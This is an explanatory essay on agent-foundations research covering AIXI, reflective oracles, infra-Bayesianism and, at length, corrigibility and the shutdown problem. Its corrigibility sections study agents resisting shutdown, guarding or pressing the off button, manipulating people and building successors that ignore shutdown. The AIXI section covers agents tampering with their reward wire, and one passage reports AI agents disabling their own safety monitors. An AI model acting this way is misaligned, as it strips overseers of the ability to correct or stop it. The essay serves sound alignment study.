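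Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only two programs are still consistent with it, a 20-bit program that prints 01 forever and a 30-bit program that prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor assigns a probability of 1,024/1,025 to the next bit being 0.

If a rival method of prediction is a program 100 bits long, Solomonoff's predictor always gives the actual sequence at least $2^{-100}$ times the probability that the rival gives it. Although this factor is tiny, it stays the same however long the sequence gets, so the rival's total advantage is limited. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the guarantee holds even if the world is not computable. The predictor is not computable, because some programs run forever without printing anything and no general method can identify them all.

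### AIXI

Hutter's agent, AIXI, uses the same weights to choose actions. At each step it sends an action $a$ to its environment and gets back an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k = \underset{a_k}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

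The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- $q$ is a program that might describe the environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is the universal computer that runs it. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that turn the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ into exactly the listed observations and rewards. Programs that disagree with the agent's actual past drop out.
- $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is the total reward from now until the last step, $m$.
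- Each sum over $o$ and $r$ covers everything the environment might send back at that step.
- Each "max" picks the best action at a later step, given what the agent will have seen by then. "Argmax" picks the best action now.

Suppose AIXI has one step left and can pull a left or a right lever. Two programs fit its past. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for the left lever and nothing for the right, and a 12-bit program does the reverse. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the left lever's expected reward is four times as high and AIXI pulls it. When more steps remain, the formula also includes the value of what AIXI would learn from an action, so it may explore.

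*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes the AIXI framework as the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit. But even on its own terms, AIXI is a weaker ideal than Solomonoff's predictor. Choosing a different universal computer changes the predictor's guarantees only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can make AIXI misbehave drastically. For example, on some universal computers, a very short program describes a world like ours, except that an agent that moves never gets another reward. If AIXI gets a little reward for sitting still, it may sit still forever and never find out that the program is wrong. They also showed that every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some.

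### What an agent outside the world gets wrong

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. AIXI is also separate from its environment and larger than it, and it receives its rewards through the same channel as its observations.

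Suppose AIXI runs on a computer and controls a robot that could drop an anvil on that computer. Every program $q$ in the formula accepts actions right up to step $m$, and the formula assumes that the agent will go on choosing the best ones. So AIXI can't represent the anvil as destroying the thing that does the choosing. The closest it comes to representing death is a program that stops producing output early. Such a program contributes nothing to the last sum, as if its rewards were all zero. If rewards range from 0 to 1, AIXI therefore avoids death. But if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, zero becomes the best possible total and AIXI seeks death, although subtracting a constant ought to change nothing. Experience doesn't teach AIXI to be careful either, because all its evidence comes from times when it survived. Its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course falls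 towards zero, whatever the real danger.

In *Anvil Problem*, Fox mentions redefining AIXI's behaviour "off-policy", meaning after its actual actions have differed from those it would have chosen, as a possible patch. If small knocks made the robot's arm slip, AIXI could treat the slips as part of its history and learn that knocks tend to precede low rewards. The patch relies on AIXI generalizing from small knocks to anvils before it encounters one.

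The reward channel creates a different problem. Suppose a camera counts the diamonds a robot makes and sends the count down a wire as the reward. The hypotheses "the reward is the number of diamonds" and "the reward is the number on the wire" fit the robot's past equally well. If the robot can reach the wire, the second hypothesis predicts far more reward for tampering than the first does for making diamonds, and nothing in the formula counts against tampering. Soares and Fallenstein made this objection to a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter had based on AIXI. The agents that score best on it are likely to be those that seize control of their observations, so a better measure would have to score what happens in the world.

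AIXI also can't accurately model another AIXI. All its hypotheses are computable, and AIXI isn't, so when two AIXIs share a world, neither has a hypothesis that accurately describes the other. The guarantee of limited loss still covers each one's predictions, but little else is certain when the truth is not among the hypotheses. For example, a reasoner might think a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, when in fact it is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Over a long run of tosses, the reasoner becomes nearly certain of 60%, then nearly certain of 40%, and keeps switching forever.

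Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI succeeds by being much bigger than anything it has to learn about, while a real agent has to solve problems that AIXI never faces. They don't fault AIXI for being impossible to run, since a theory can explain things without being practical.

### Naturalised induction and the search for diamond

In Solomonoff's theory, any program is a possible world, shorter programs are more likely, and a reasoner is scored by how well it predicts the next bit. The agenda's problem of *naturalised induction* is to specify the possible worlds, how likely each one is and how to score a reasoner when the world itself computes that reasoner. The set of possible worlds should then include only those that contain the reasoner, rather than every program. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no definition of that set for a given algorithm, or of a simplicity prior over it.

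One proposal divides the agent's model into three parts: what it knows about itself by introspection, a hypothesis about the physical universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. A robot's bridging hypothesis might be that a certain pattern of voltages in a certain chip is its experience of seeing red. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this structure is right, and remark that nobody imagines babies learning this way. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in the other direction by modelling the agent as some of the bits on the tape of the machine computing the universe. Their model includes every difficulty of being in the world, but in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) think that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

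*Ontology identification* is the problem of finding what a goal refers to in a model of the world. (An ontology is the set of kinds of things that a model contains, such as atoms or fields.) The Jupiter-sized computer with the goal of making diamond faced this problem because it had to find carbon atoms inside its models. Soares and Fallenstein add that the problem gets harder when physics turns out to differ from the agent's model. If the model simulates atoms one by one, a routine might find the carbon and count it. But suppose the agent discovers a program that predicts its observations better by computing a quantum state, without listing any atoms. The old routine may find no diamond in any possible future, which leaves the agent with no reason to prefer one plan to another. Or the routine may match some other pattern in the new program, and the agent will then work to produce that pattern.

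Demski and Garrabrant call such a change an ontological crisis. They observe that people keep their values through these crises because those values concern objects in high-level models, such as tables and chairs. People do not care less about chairs when physicists revise their account of what chairs are made of. An agent might keep its goals in the same way, but it would need models at several levels and a way to translate between them, and ordinary probability theory does not describe either well. It is also unclear what should happen to a goal when the high-level model changes.

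### Emmy's four problems

*Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who is outside the world he acts on, with Emmy, who is part of hers. Emmy has no fixed boundary through which she sends actions and receives observations. She is smaller than her world, can think about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant used these complications to divide the program into four problems.

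*Decision theory* now includes logical counterfactuals and updateless choice. *Embedded world-models* combines naturalised induction, ontological crises and logical uncertainty. *Robust delegation* covers trust in successors, corrigibility and the learning of human values. The original agenda had placed the last two under two other headings. *Subsystem alignment* is the biggest addition. An agent that searches for a good way to make money might create a part of itself that pursues only money, and that part could work against the agent as a whole. This can also happen by accident if a search covers enough possible programs that some of them are agents.

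The new arrangement traced these problems to a common source but didn't solve any of them. For example, Emmy's logical uncertainty and her difficulty in trusting successors arise because she is too small to work everything out. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four problems overlap, so a solution to one that assumes the others away may be of little use.

### Reflective oracles

When agents predict each other, it can happen that one agent learns what the other predicts and then does something else, so that no prediction would be right. If the agents try to predict each other by running each other's programs, they may also never finish.

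In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around both difficulties. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. Usually, an oracle that answers questions about ordinary programs cannot answer the same questions about programs that use it. Those programs require a stronger oracle, programs that use the stronger oracle require one stronger still, and so on. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that use the oracle itself. Each question has the form "On this input, does program $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

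Consider a program $T$ that queries the oracle on whether $T$ is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $z$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - z$. If $1 - z$ were more than one half, the oracle would always have to answer yes. Then $z$ would be 1 and $1 - z$ would be 0, which is a contradiction. If $1 - z$ were less than one half, the oracle would always have to answer no, which leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent value is $z = \tfrac12$. $T$ then outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly because this probability equals the threshold.

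A similar rule covers programs that may run forever, whose output probabilities can add up to less than 1. The oracle behaves as if the missing probability belonged to one output or another. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist with a fixed-point argument like the one used to set a logical inductor's prices.

MIRI's researchers then built a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. The agent is itself such a program, so it no longer has to be more powerful than every hypothesis it considers. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. The agent's main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it has no need to trust a successor that thinks better than it does, and it is unclear how it would treat self-improvement.

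### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game will learn to predict one another if each starts by giving some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. Play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

It is difficult to find a large set of strategies for which this works. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that adding a missing strategy can leave another one missing. If the first player's best strategy is missing from the second player's list, we can add it. But this changes what the second player expects, and so may change the second player's best strategy to one that is missing from the first player's list. The set has to contain, from the start, the best responses of players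 who expect each other to use strategies from it.

In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found such a set, which consists of all the strategies that a program with a given reflective oracle can carry out. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. Their paper, which Leike and Taylor co-wrote, supplies the missing proof, which has two main steps.

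First, the set contains a strategy that gives at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other strategy in the set gives to a sequence of moves. A player can use this strategy as its model of an unknown opponent. Second, the set contains a best response to any such model. A program can estimate the values of two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as precisely as it likes, but if they are exactly equal it will never find out which is higher. So the player considers a program that outputs $\alpha$ with probability

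$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big),$$

where $V$ is the value of an action on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The answer is yes if $\alpha$ is better and no if $\beta$ is better. If they tie, either answer is fine.

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The theorem implies that purely rational players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads about half the time, although nothing requires them to randomize. This happens because the two choices become exactly equal in value and the oracle breaks the tie. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had argued in 2001 that learning fails if a small random amount is added to every payoff, since exact ties then almost never occur. Their argument doesn't apply here because it needs payoffs that can be any real number,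 and these games have computable payoffs.

Wyeth and colleagues use *Thompson sampling* for games whose rules the players don't know. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it explore where an ordinary Bayesian player might think exploring too dangerous. Such players approach equilibrium in any computable game, even if they start out unaware that other players exist.

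There is also a reflective oracle that a program can approximate with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. As with logical induction, the program generally can't compute how close its guesses are. The assumption that all the players consult the same oracle is more awkward, because an oracle's random answers and its treatment of programs that never halt are partly arbitrary, so two oracles can disagree. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for separate people, though they think it may suit a single agent that predicts itself.

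### Predicting one's own actions

A more direct way to put AIXI into its world is to let it predict its own actions along with everything else. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tested the assumption with "joint AIXI", which applies Solomonoff's weights to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards.

One example is a world that repeats each action back to the agent: it perceives 1 if it does 1, and 0 if it does 0. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily. But for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident of the rule, although the rule always holds. The proof relies on an earlier theorem in which an adversary chooses the unpredictable bits by looking at the predictor's own forecasts. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. If joint AIXI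 rescales them to add up to 1 at every step, it learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to environments with some randomness is an open problem. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that keep it from becoming confident of the rule, so the failure result shows only that it can fail when something else picks its actions.

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave a much fuller account of agents that predict themselves. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* have beliefs about whole universes that include the agent's own behaviour. An agent's action can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, such an agent cooperates because it expects its twin to make the same choice.

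A preference for short programs makes agents expect such similarities. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent. A universe with two unrelated agents then takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while one with two copies of the same agent takes 1,000 bits and a short instruction to use them twice. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the universe with copies starts out $2^{980}$ times as likely. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always creates some connection of this kind between an agent's policy and its environment.

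The paper also proves that if these agents assign nonzero probability to the universe they are in, a condition known as a grain of truth, they approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent then acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are related to those of others. To meet the grain-of-truth condition, the paper constructs a Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles. This predictor can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

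"Subjective" here means that an agent's predictions become accurate for what actually happens, but its beliefs about actions it never takes may stay wrong, as in the five-and-ten problem. The agents approach an equilibrium that reflects their actual similarity only if further conditions hold. They also follow evidential decision theory, so anyone who thinks an agent should keep smoking in the lesion problem will want to know when similarity is a good reason to act.

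### Hypotheses that leave things open

Reflective oracles expand an agent's set of hypotheses to include the true one. An agent much smaller than its world can't rely on this, because it may be unable to store even one complete description of the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for such agents. Its hypotheses can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

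Take a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits could be anything. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must give probabilities to the odd bits too. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set $I$ of all probability distributions that obey the rule, with no view about which of them is correct. (The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.) The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

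$$\pi^* = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \min_{\mu \in I}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U]$ is the expected utility of policy $\pi$ if distribution $\mu$ is correct. Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays \$1 if the next even bit matches the one before it. It earns 40 cents under every distribution in $I$, so the agent buys it. A ticket at the same price that pays \$1 if the next odd bit is a 1 could lose the whole 60 cents, so the agent declines. This caution has a cost, because an agent whose hypotheses leave too much open will turn down many good bets.

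If the agent updated each distribution separately on new evidence and then looked for the worst case again, it might abandon a plan that it had been right to make. Kosoy and Appel's agent therefore also tracks how probable each distribution made the evidence, and the utility it expected in the cases that did not happen. Its later choices then agree with its original plan, much as a UDT agent's do. In 2021 Kosoy extended the theory to naturalised induction under the name *infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

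Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, combined incomplete hypotheses with reflective oracles. Joint AIXI failed to learn the rule about even bits, and ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn it too. Kusum proved that the reflective version learns it, along with any other computable rule that sets upper and lower limits on the probability of the next bit. This holds however the unrestricted bits arise, even if no program could produce them.

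The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and otherwise copies the predictor's forecasts. Ordinary Solomonoff induction includes no such hypothesis, because no program can compute the forecasts it would need to copy. A program with a reflective oracle can compute the reflective predictor's forecasts, so the reflective predictor does include the hypothesis, and the guarantee of limited loss applies to it. For a rule that takes 50 bits to describe, the expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,700 plus a constant that is the same for every rule. Kusum's theorem also resolves the question about random patterns for the reflective predictor, though the question remains open for the ordinary one. The theorem covers only prediction, and the predictor still needs an oracle that no computer can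 fully provide.

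## Designing an agent that accepts correction

The tiling theorems concern agents that have no reason to rewrite themselves. If people have given such an agent the wrong goal, it also has a reason to stop them from rewriting it. The agenda's work on error tolerance looks for *corrigible* agents, which do not resist or manipulate people who want to correct them or shut them down.

Suppose a robot maximizes the number of paperclips, and its programmers decide they would rather have staples. The robot judges their plan by its current utility function, which counts only paperclips. If it switched to making staples, there would be few paperclips, so it prefers to prevent the change. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that the robot would have this preference even if it knew its programmers had always meant to ask for staples, because nothing in its utility function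 rewards acting on their intentions.

### Penalties and uncertainty

Even if the programmers subtracted utility for deceiving people or blocking the off switch, the robot would still gain if they wrongly believed that it shared their goal. It would therefore have a reason to look for ways of influencing them that fall outside the programmed definition of deception. Soares and colleagues object to running such a search at all, even one that will probably fail. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by building in a small refrigerator to counteract the heat.

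Another approach is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal and let it learn from people. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2017, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the person knows whether the action is good and the robot does not, waiting is the robot's best choice, because an order to stop would be evidence that the action is bad.

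An agent that is uncertain about what people value has reason to obey a shutdown order only while the order tells it something it does not already know. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must maximize people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. The agent studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people because it has no doubt about the faulty instruction itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows more generally that agents that learn values need not obey a shutdown command if their model of what people value is wrong. To be safe, an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that, even under ideal assumptions, giving either the person or the AI more information can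 make the AI defer to the person less often.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues reduced correction to its crudest form, a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which may be flawed, and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into one function $U$ whose maximizer

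1. shuts down if the programmers press the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it,
3. has no incentive to press it or to get someone else to press it,
4. builds sub-agents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise maximizes $U_N$.

The simplest combination uses $U_S$ if the button is pressed and $U_N$ otherwise. Suppose a robot is building a wall worth 10. If it only builds, there is a 40% chance that the button is pressed. Guarding the button lowers the chance to 10%, and trying to press it raises the chance to 90%. Either distraction reduces the wall's value to 9. The table shows the robot's expected utility for each choice.

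| First action | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 2 | Shutdown worth 20 | With indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 40% | 6.8 | 14 | 10 |
| Guard the button | 10% | 8.3 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Press the button | 90% | 2.7 | 18.9 | 9 |

Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 to a robot. If shutting down is worth 2, the robot guards its shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 20, the robot presses the button, and if it could not reach the button, it might do something alarming to make people press it. A value of 10 would give the robot no reason to do either, but the right value changes with the robot's prospects. If the robot then won a lottery, continuing would be worth more than 10, and it would again have a reason to guard the button. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) nevertheless proposes agents that seek shutdown, and argues that they need not manipulate people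 into shutting them down.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, had suggested adjusting the balance automatically. LessWrong's page *utility indifference* describes his idea as the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues study this version:

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if } o \notin \text{Press} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if } o \in \text{Press,} \end{cases}$$

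$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid o \notin \text{Press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid o \in \text{Press};\, a_1].$$

The agent takes action $a_1$, observes $o$, and then takes action $a_2$. "Press" is the set of observations in which someone has pressed the button. The correction $f$ adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down.

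In the example with shutdown worth 2, a robot that works gets a correction of 10 − 2 = 8, so it expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. It expects only 9 if it guards the button or presses it, so it leaves the button alone and builds the wall. After a press, shutting down is worth 2 + 8 = 10 and carrying on 0 + 8 = 8, so it shuts down. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent always acts on $U_S$ after a press, and that it will not give up any $U_N$, however little, to change the chance of a press.

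### What an indifferent agent neglects

The same theorem shows the design's flaw. Until the agent sees the button pressed, it behaves exactly like one that maximizes $U_N$ and believes nobody will ever press the button, so it would not spend even a penny to repair a loose wire in the button.

The robot also has no reason to make the machines it builds respond to the button. Suppose it writes software for its cranes. Software that stops the cranes after a press gives a wall worth 10, and software that ignores the button gives one worth 10.01. Even if $U_S$ rates cranes that keep running after a press at −1,000, the robot writes the software that ignores the button, because the correction term rises from 8 to 1,010.01 and cancels the entire penalty. Armstrong's own version of the method avoids this failure, but its agents act as if they had false beliefs and can take bad gambles.

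The correction can also give the agent a reason to have the button pressed when its luck is bad. Suppose an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected value is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of $U_N$ without a press would be 10. The correction would give the agent the same 10 after a press, so it builds the arm. For the same reason, an agent that expected people to shut it down after good news would have an incentive to change those people.

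Soares and colleagues thought that a better theory of counterfactuals might solve the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about successors, because an agent that cares about its successors' off switches must sometimes sacrifice $U_N$, and nobody had said how much. An agent that put protecting shutdown above everything else might use all its resources to check its switch again and again. Shutting down is also hard to define for an agent whose cranes are holding loads in the air.

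*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a later design that covers successors and meets six requirements. The result depends on several formal conditions, on physical precautions in building the agent, and on the agent being able to avoid triggering a penalty term in its world. Even then, the agent may lobby people for other reasons. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still treats stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

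### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that the difficulty does not depend on the agent's having a utility function. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. In the first theorem these choices affect only the chance of a press, and the agent

- ranks two options the same way whatever else is on offer,
- ranks them consistently, so that if it likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, it likes $X$ at least as much as $Z$,
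- thinks at least one step ahead,
- prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers,
- does not mind if probability moves between outcomes it likes equally, and
- does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

An agent with a shutdown button has a reason to stop people from pressing it if the agent prefers to stay on, and a reason to get them to press it if the agent prefers to be off. It would have no reason to do either if it had no preference between the two.

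Thornley's second theorem shows that a useful agent with *complete* preferences can only rarely lack a preference between a short run and a long one. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or likes them exactly equally. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it likes a short run with 3 facts exactly as much as a long run with 3, it must prefer a long run with 4 to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers one run to the other.

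The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent a shutdown. Suppose an agent is patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 now, and is indifferent to adding a final step with no discoveries. It will then give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would make it lose the 101. More patient agents will give up more. Thornley concludes that an agent's usefulness conflicts with people's ability to shut it down, since impatient agents are less useful.

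The first theorem would not apply to an agent that disliked tampering. Thornley doubts that training can guarantee such a dislike. An agent that learns not to block the button might still build a decoy button, make threats or copy itself, and it might tamper despite its dislike if the gain were large enough. *The Veto Variable* reports Christiano's more hopeful suggestion that rewarding deference in training may make corrigibility stable. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. The incidents do not directly test these formal models, whose agents have precisely defined preferences.

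Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He argues that an urgent request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and that an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it has ignored a request. Thorstad accepts that agents will not always do what we want, but thinks it takes much more argument to show that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

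His objection weakens the theorem as evidence that catastrophe is likely, but it does not guarantee that an agent will behave as intended. Someone would still have to show that the agent learns the right thing from the request, and the agent that drugs people fails to learn it.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley proposes solving this by giving up completeness. An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options if it neither prefers one nor likes them equally. Unlike a tie, a gap can remain when either option improves slightly. The fact-finding agent could then prefer 5 facts to 4 in runs of the same length but have no preference between any short run and any long one, even if the long one contained more facts. Thornley calls this pattern *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST.

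Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds where they could delay shutdown by stepping on a button. The reward encouraged them to vary the length of their runs at random while collecting as many coins as possible for each length. They learned to do both almost optimally.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents much less useful. Suppose a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. A trained agent chooses each length about half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand times as many coins. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, and ignores how not paying affects his chance of going to jail. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness differs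 from the total number of coins. The loss is partly deliberate, since an agent that valued longer runs would have a reason to resist shutdown, but it also occurs when the way of running longer is harmless.

### Nayebi's ranked goals

Another approach keeps complete preferences but gives obedience more weight than the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five utilities, in descending order of weight: waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. With weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and a task utility between −1 and 1, acting without approval lowers the agent's total utility by 14 points, while succeeding at the task instead of failing raises it by only 2. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues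 for combining incomplete preferences with a stricter kind of ranking, in which no amount of a lower good can make up for the loss of a higher one.

Nayebi proves that in a single round of an off-switch game, every optimal agent of this kind waits for approval, leaves the switch working, says only true things and avoids irreversible effects. It then does the task as well as those limits allow. The result holds even if the person is irrational or poorly informed. If the agent learns the utilities imperfectly or plans slightly badly, its chance of breaking the rules rises in proportion to the error.

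These guarantees depend on how well the five utilities capture what people mean. The truthfulness term, for example, checks each sentence separately, so an agent could mislead someone with true sentences without lowering its score on that term. Nayebi regards measuring the utilities accurately as an ordinary machine learning problem. But Soares and colleagues objected to penalties because a capable agent has a reason to look for cases that a definition misses, and weighting the penalties heavily does not remove that reason.

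The theorem for many rounds has a more restrictive condition. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the value now of one unit of reward at the next step. Nayebi requires each of three safety margins, calculated from the weights, to exceed $x = 2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest possible reward in a round. If we count that largest reward as 1, the weights on irreversible effects, truth and the switch must each exceed $x$, and the weight on approval must exceed $2x$. Together these weights cannot exceed 1, so $5x < 1$ and $\gamma < 1/11$. Larger weights do not help, because they also raise the largest possible reward. An agent covered by the theorem would value 101 facts at the next step less than 10 facts now, making it far less patient than Thornley's fact-finder. More patient agents might still behave well, but the theorem does not show that they would.

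Nayebi makes successors corrigible by definition. When the agent creates another agent, the new one inherits the same five utilities. He assumes this inheritance, whereas a tiling theorem would have to prove it. In November 2026 he began a series of essays on his wider program, but the first, *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026), concerns what capable agents must represent internally rather than whether they accept correction.

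Nayebi proves that if an attacker can change the agent's values, no program can decide in every case whether the altered agent will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops, and no general method can determine whether a program will stop. Nayebi also gives an efficient randomized method for checking a limited number of steps, but an agent that first misbehaves after the limit would pass.

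## Why the mathematics was so hard

Nayebi's proof that no program can vet every altered agent depends on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Related arguments appear in almost every part of agent foundations, which is one reason work on such different problems stalled at similar points.

### Reasoning about an equal

Suppose a program $P$ can predict any program that outputs 0 or 1. Given the code of a program, $x$, and an input, $y$, it returns a forecast, $P(x, y)$. Someone can then write a program $D$ that takes a piece of code $x$, uses $P$ to predict what that code will do with itself as input, and outputs the opposite:

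$$D(x) = 1 - P(x, x).$$

When $D$ runs on its own code $d$, it outputs $1 - P(d, d)$. But $P(d, d)$ is the forecast of that output, so the forecast is wrong. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after the diagonal of a table that lists every program against every input. A closely related argument, about proof instead of prediction, leads to Gödel's theorem and the Löbian obstacle.

This problem arises whenever an agent reasons about itself, or about a successor or rival of similar ability, since any of these could do what $D$ does. It doesn't arise in predicting tides, because the predictions don't affect the tides.

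The program's most successful solution was to allow probabilities as answers. No forecast of 0 or 1 can be right, because $D$ does the opposite, but the equation $p = 1 - p$ has the solution $p = \tfrac12$. The self-referring probabilities of 2013, the prices of a logical inductor and the answers of a reflective oracle all use this idea, and in each case a fixed-point theorem guarantees that consistent numbers exist. But a forecast of one half is little use to anyone who needs to know what $D$ will do.

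Diagonal arguments produce only a few awkward cases, which an agent might never meet. In the 2026 LessWrong discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a commenter gave a more mundane reason for slow progress, which is that programs are so complicated and varied that mathematicians can prove very little about them in general. Computability researchers make progress where they find extra structure, but agent foundations had relied on proofs about programs since its early days. The theorems about FairBot and PrudentBot fit this explanation, since they concern a few short programs with very simple rules.

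### From an ideal to a program that runs

Mathematicians can know that consistent probabilities exist without being able to compute them. In the starkest case, Sawin and Demski proved that no program can even approximate one attractive way of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences.

The program's researchers didn't mind if their solutions were impractical. In a 2015 account of its approach, MIRI divided the open problems of AI into those that people can already solve in principle and those that they wouldn't know how to solve with any amount of computing power. Computer vision is in the first group. Given an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers, a big enough computer could try every program up to some length as a model of the box, keep those that fit the past scores, and give the answers that score highest under the remaining models.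 Nobody can do the same for making diamond, because no such box exists to score the results.

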